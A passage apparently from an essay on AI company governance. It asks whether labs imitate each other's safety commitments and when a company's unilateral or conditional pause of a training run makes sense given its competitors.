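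Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other. After Anthropic promised to let in outside evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei says that other companies often become much more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. But letting in evaluators costs far less than stopping a training run, and no company has announced a pause expressly because a rival had paused.

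The objection about rivals is therefore serious for a long pause by a company with a short lead, when its competitors would soon create the same danger anyway. It is weak when the pause is short, the company is well ahead, or the danger is a fault in the company's own systems. A company that tries a conditional pause should announce beforehand how long it will wait and what its rivals would have to do for the pause to continue. Irving warns that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence, and a rival slowing down a little for its own reasons would be ambiguous evidence.
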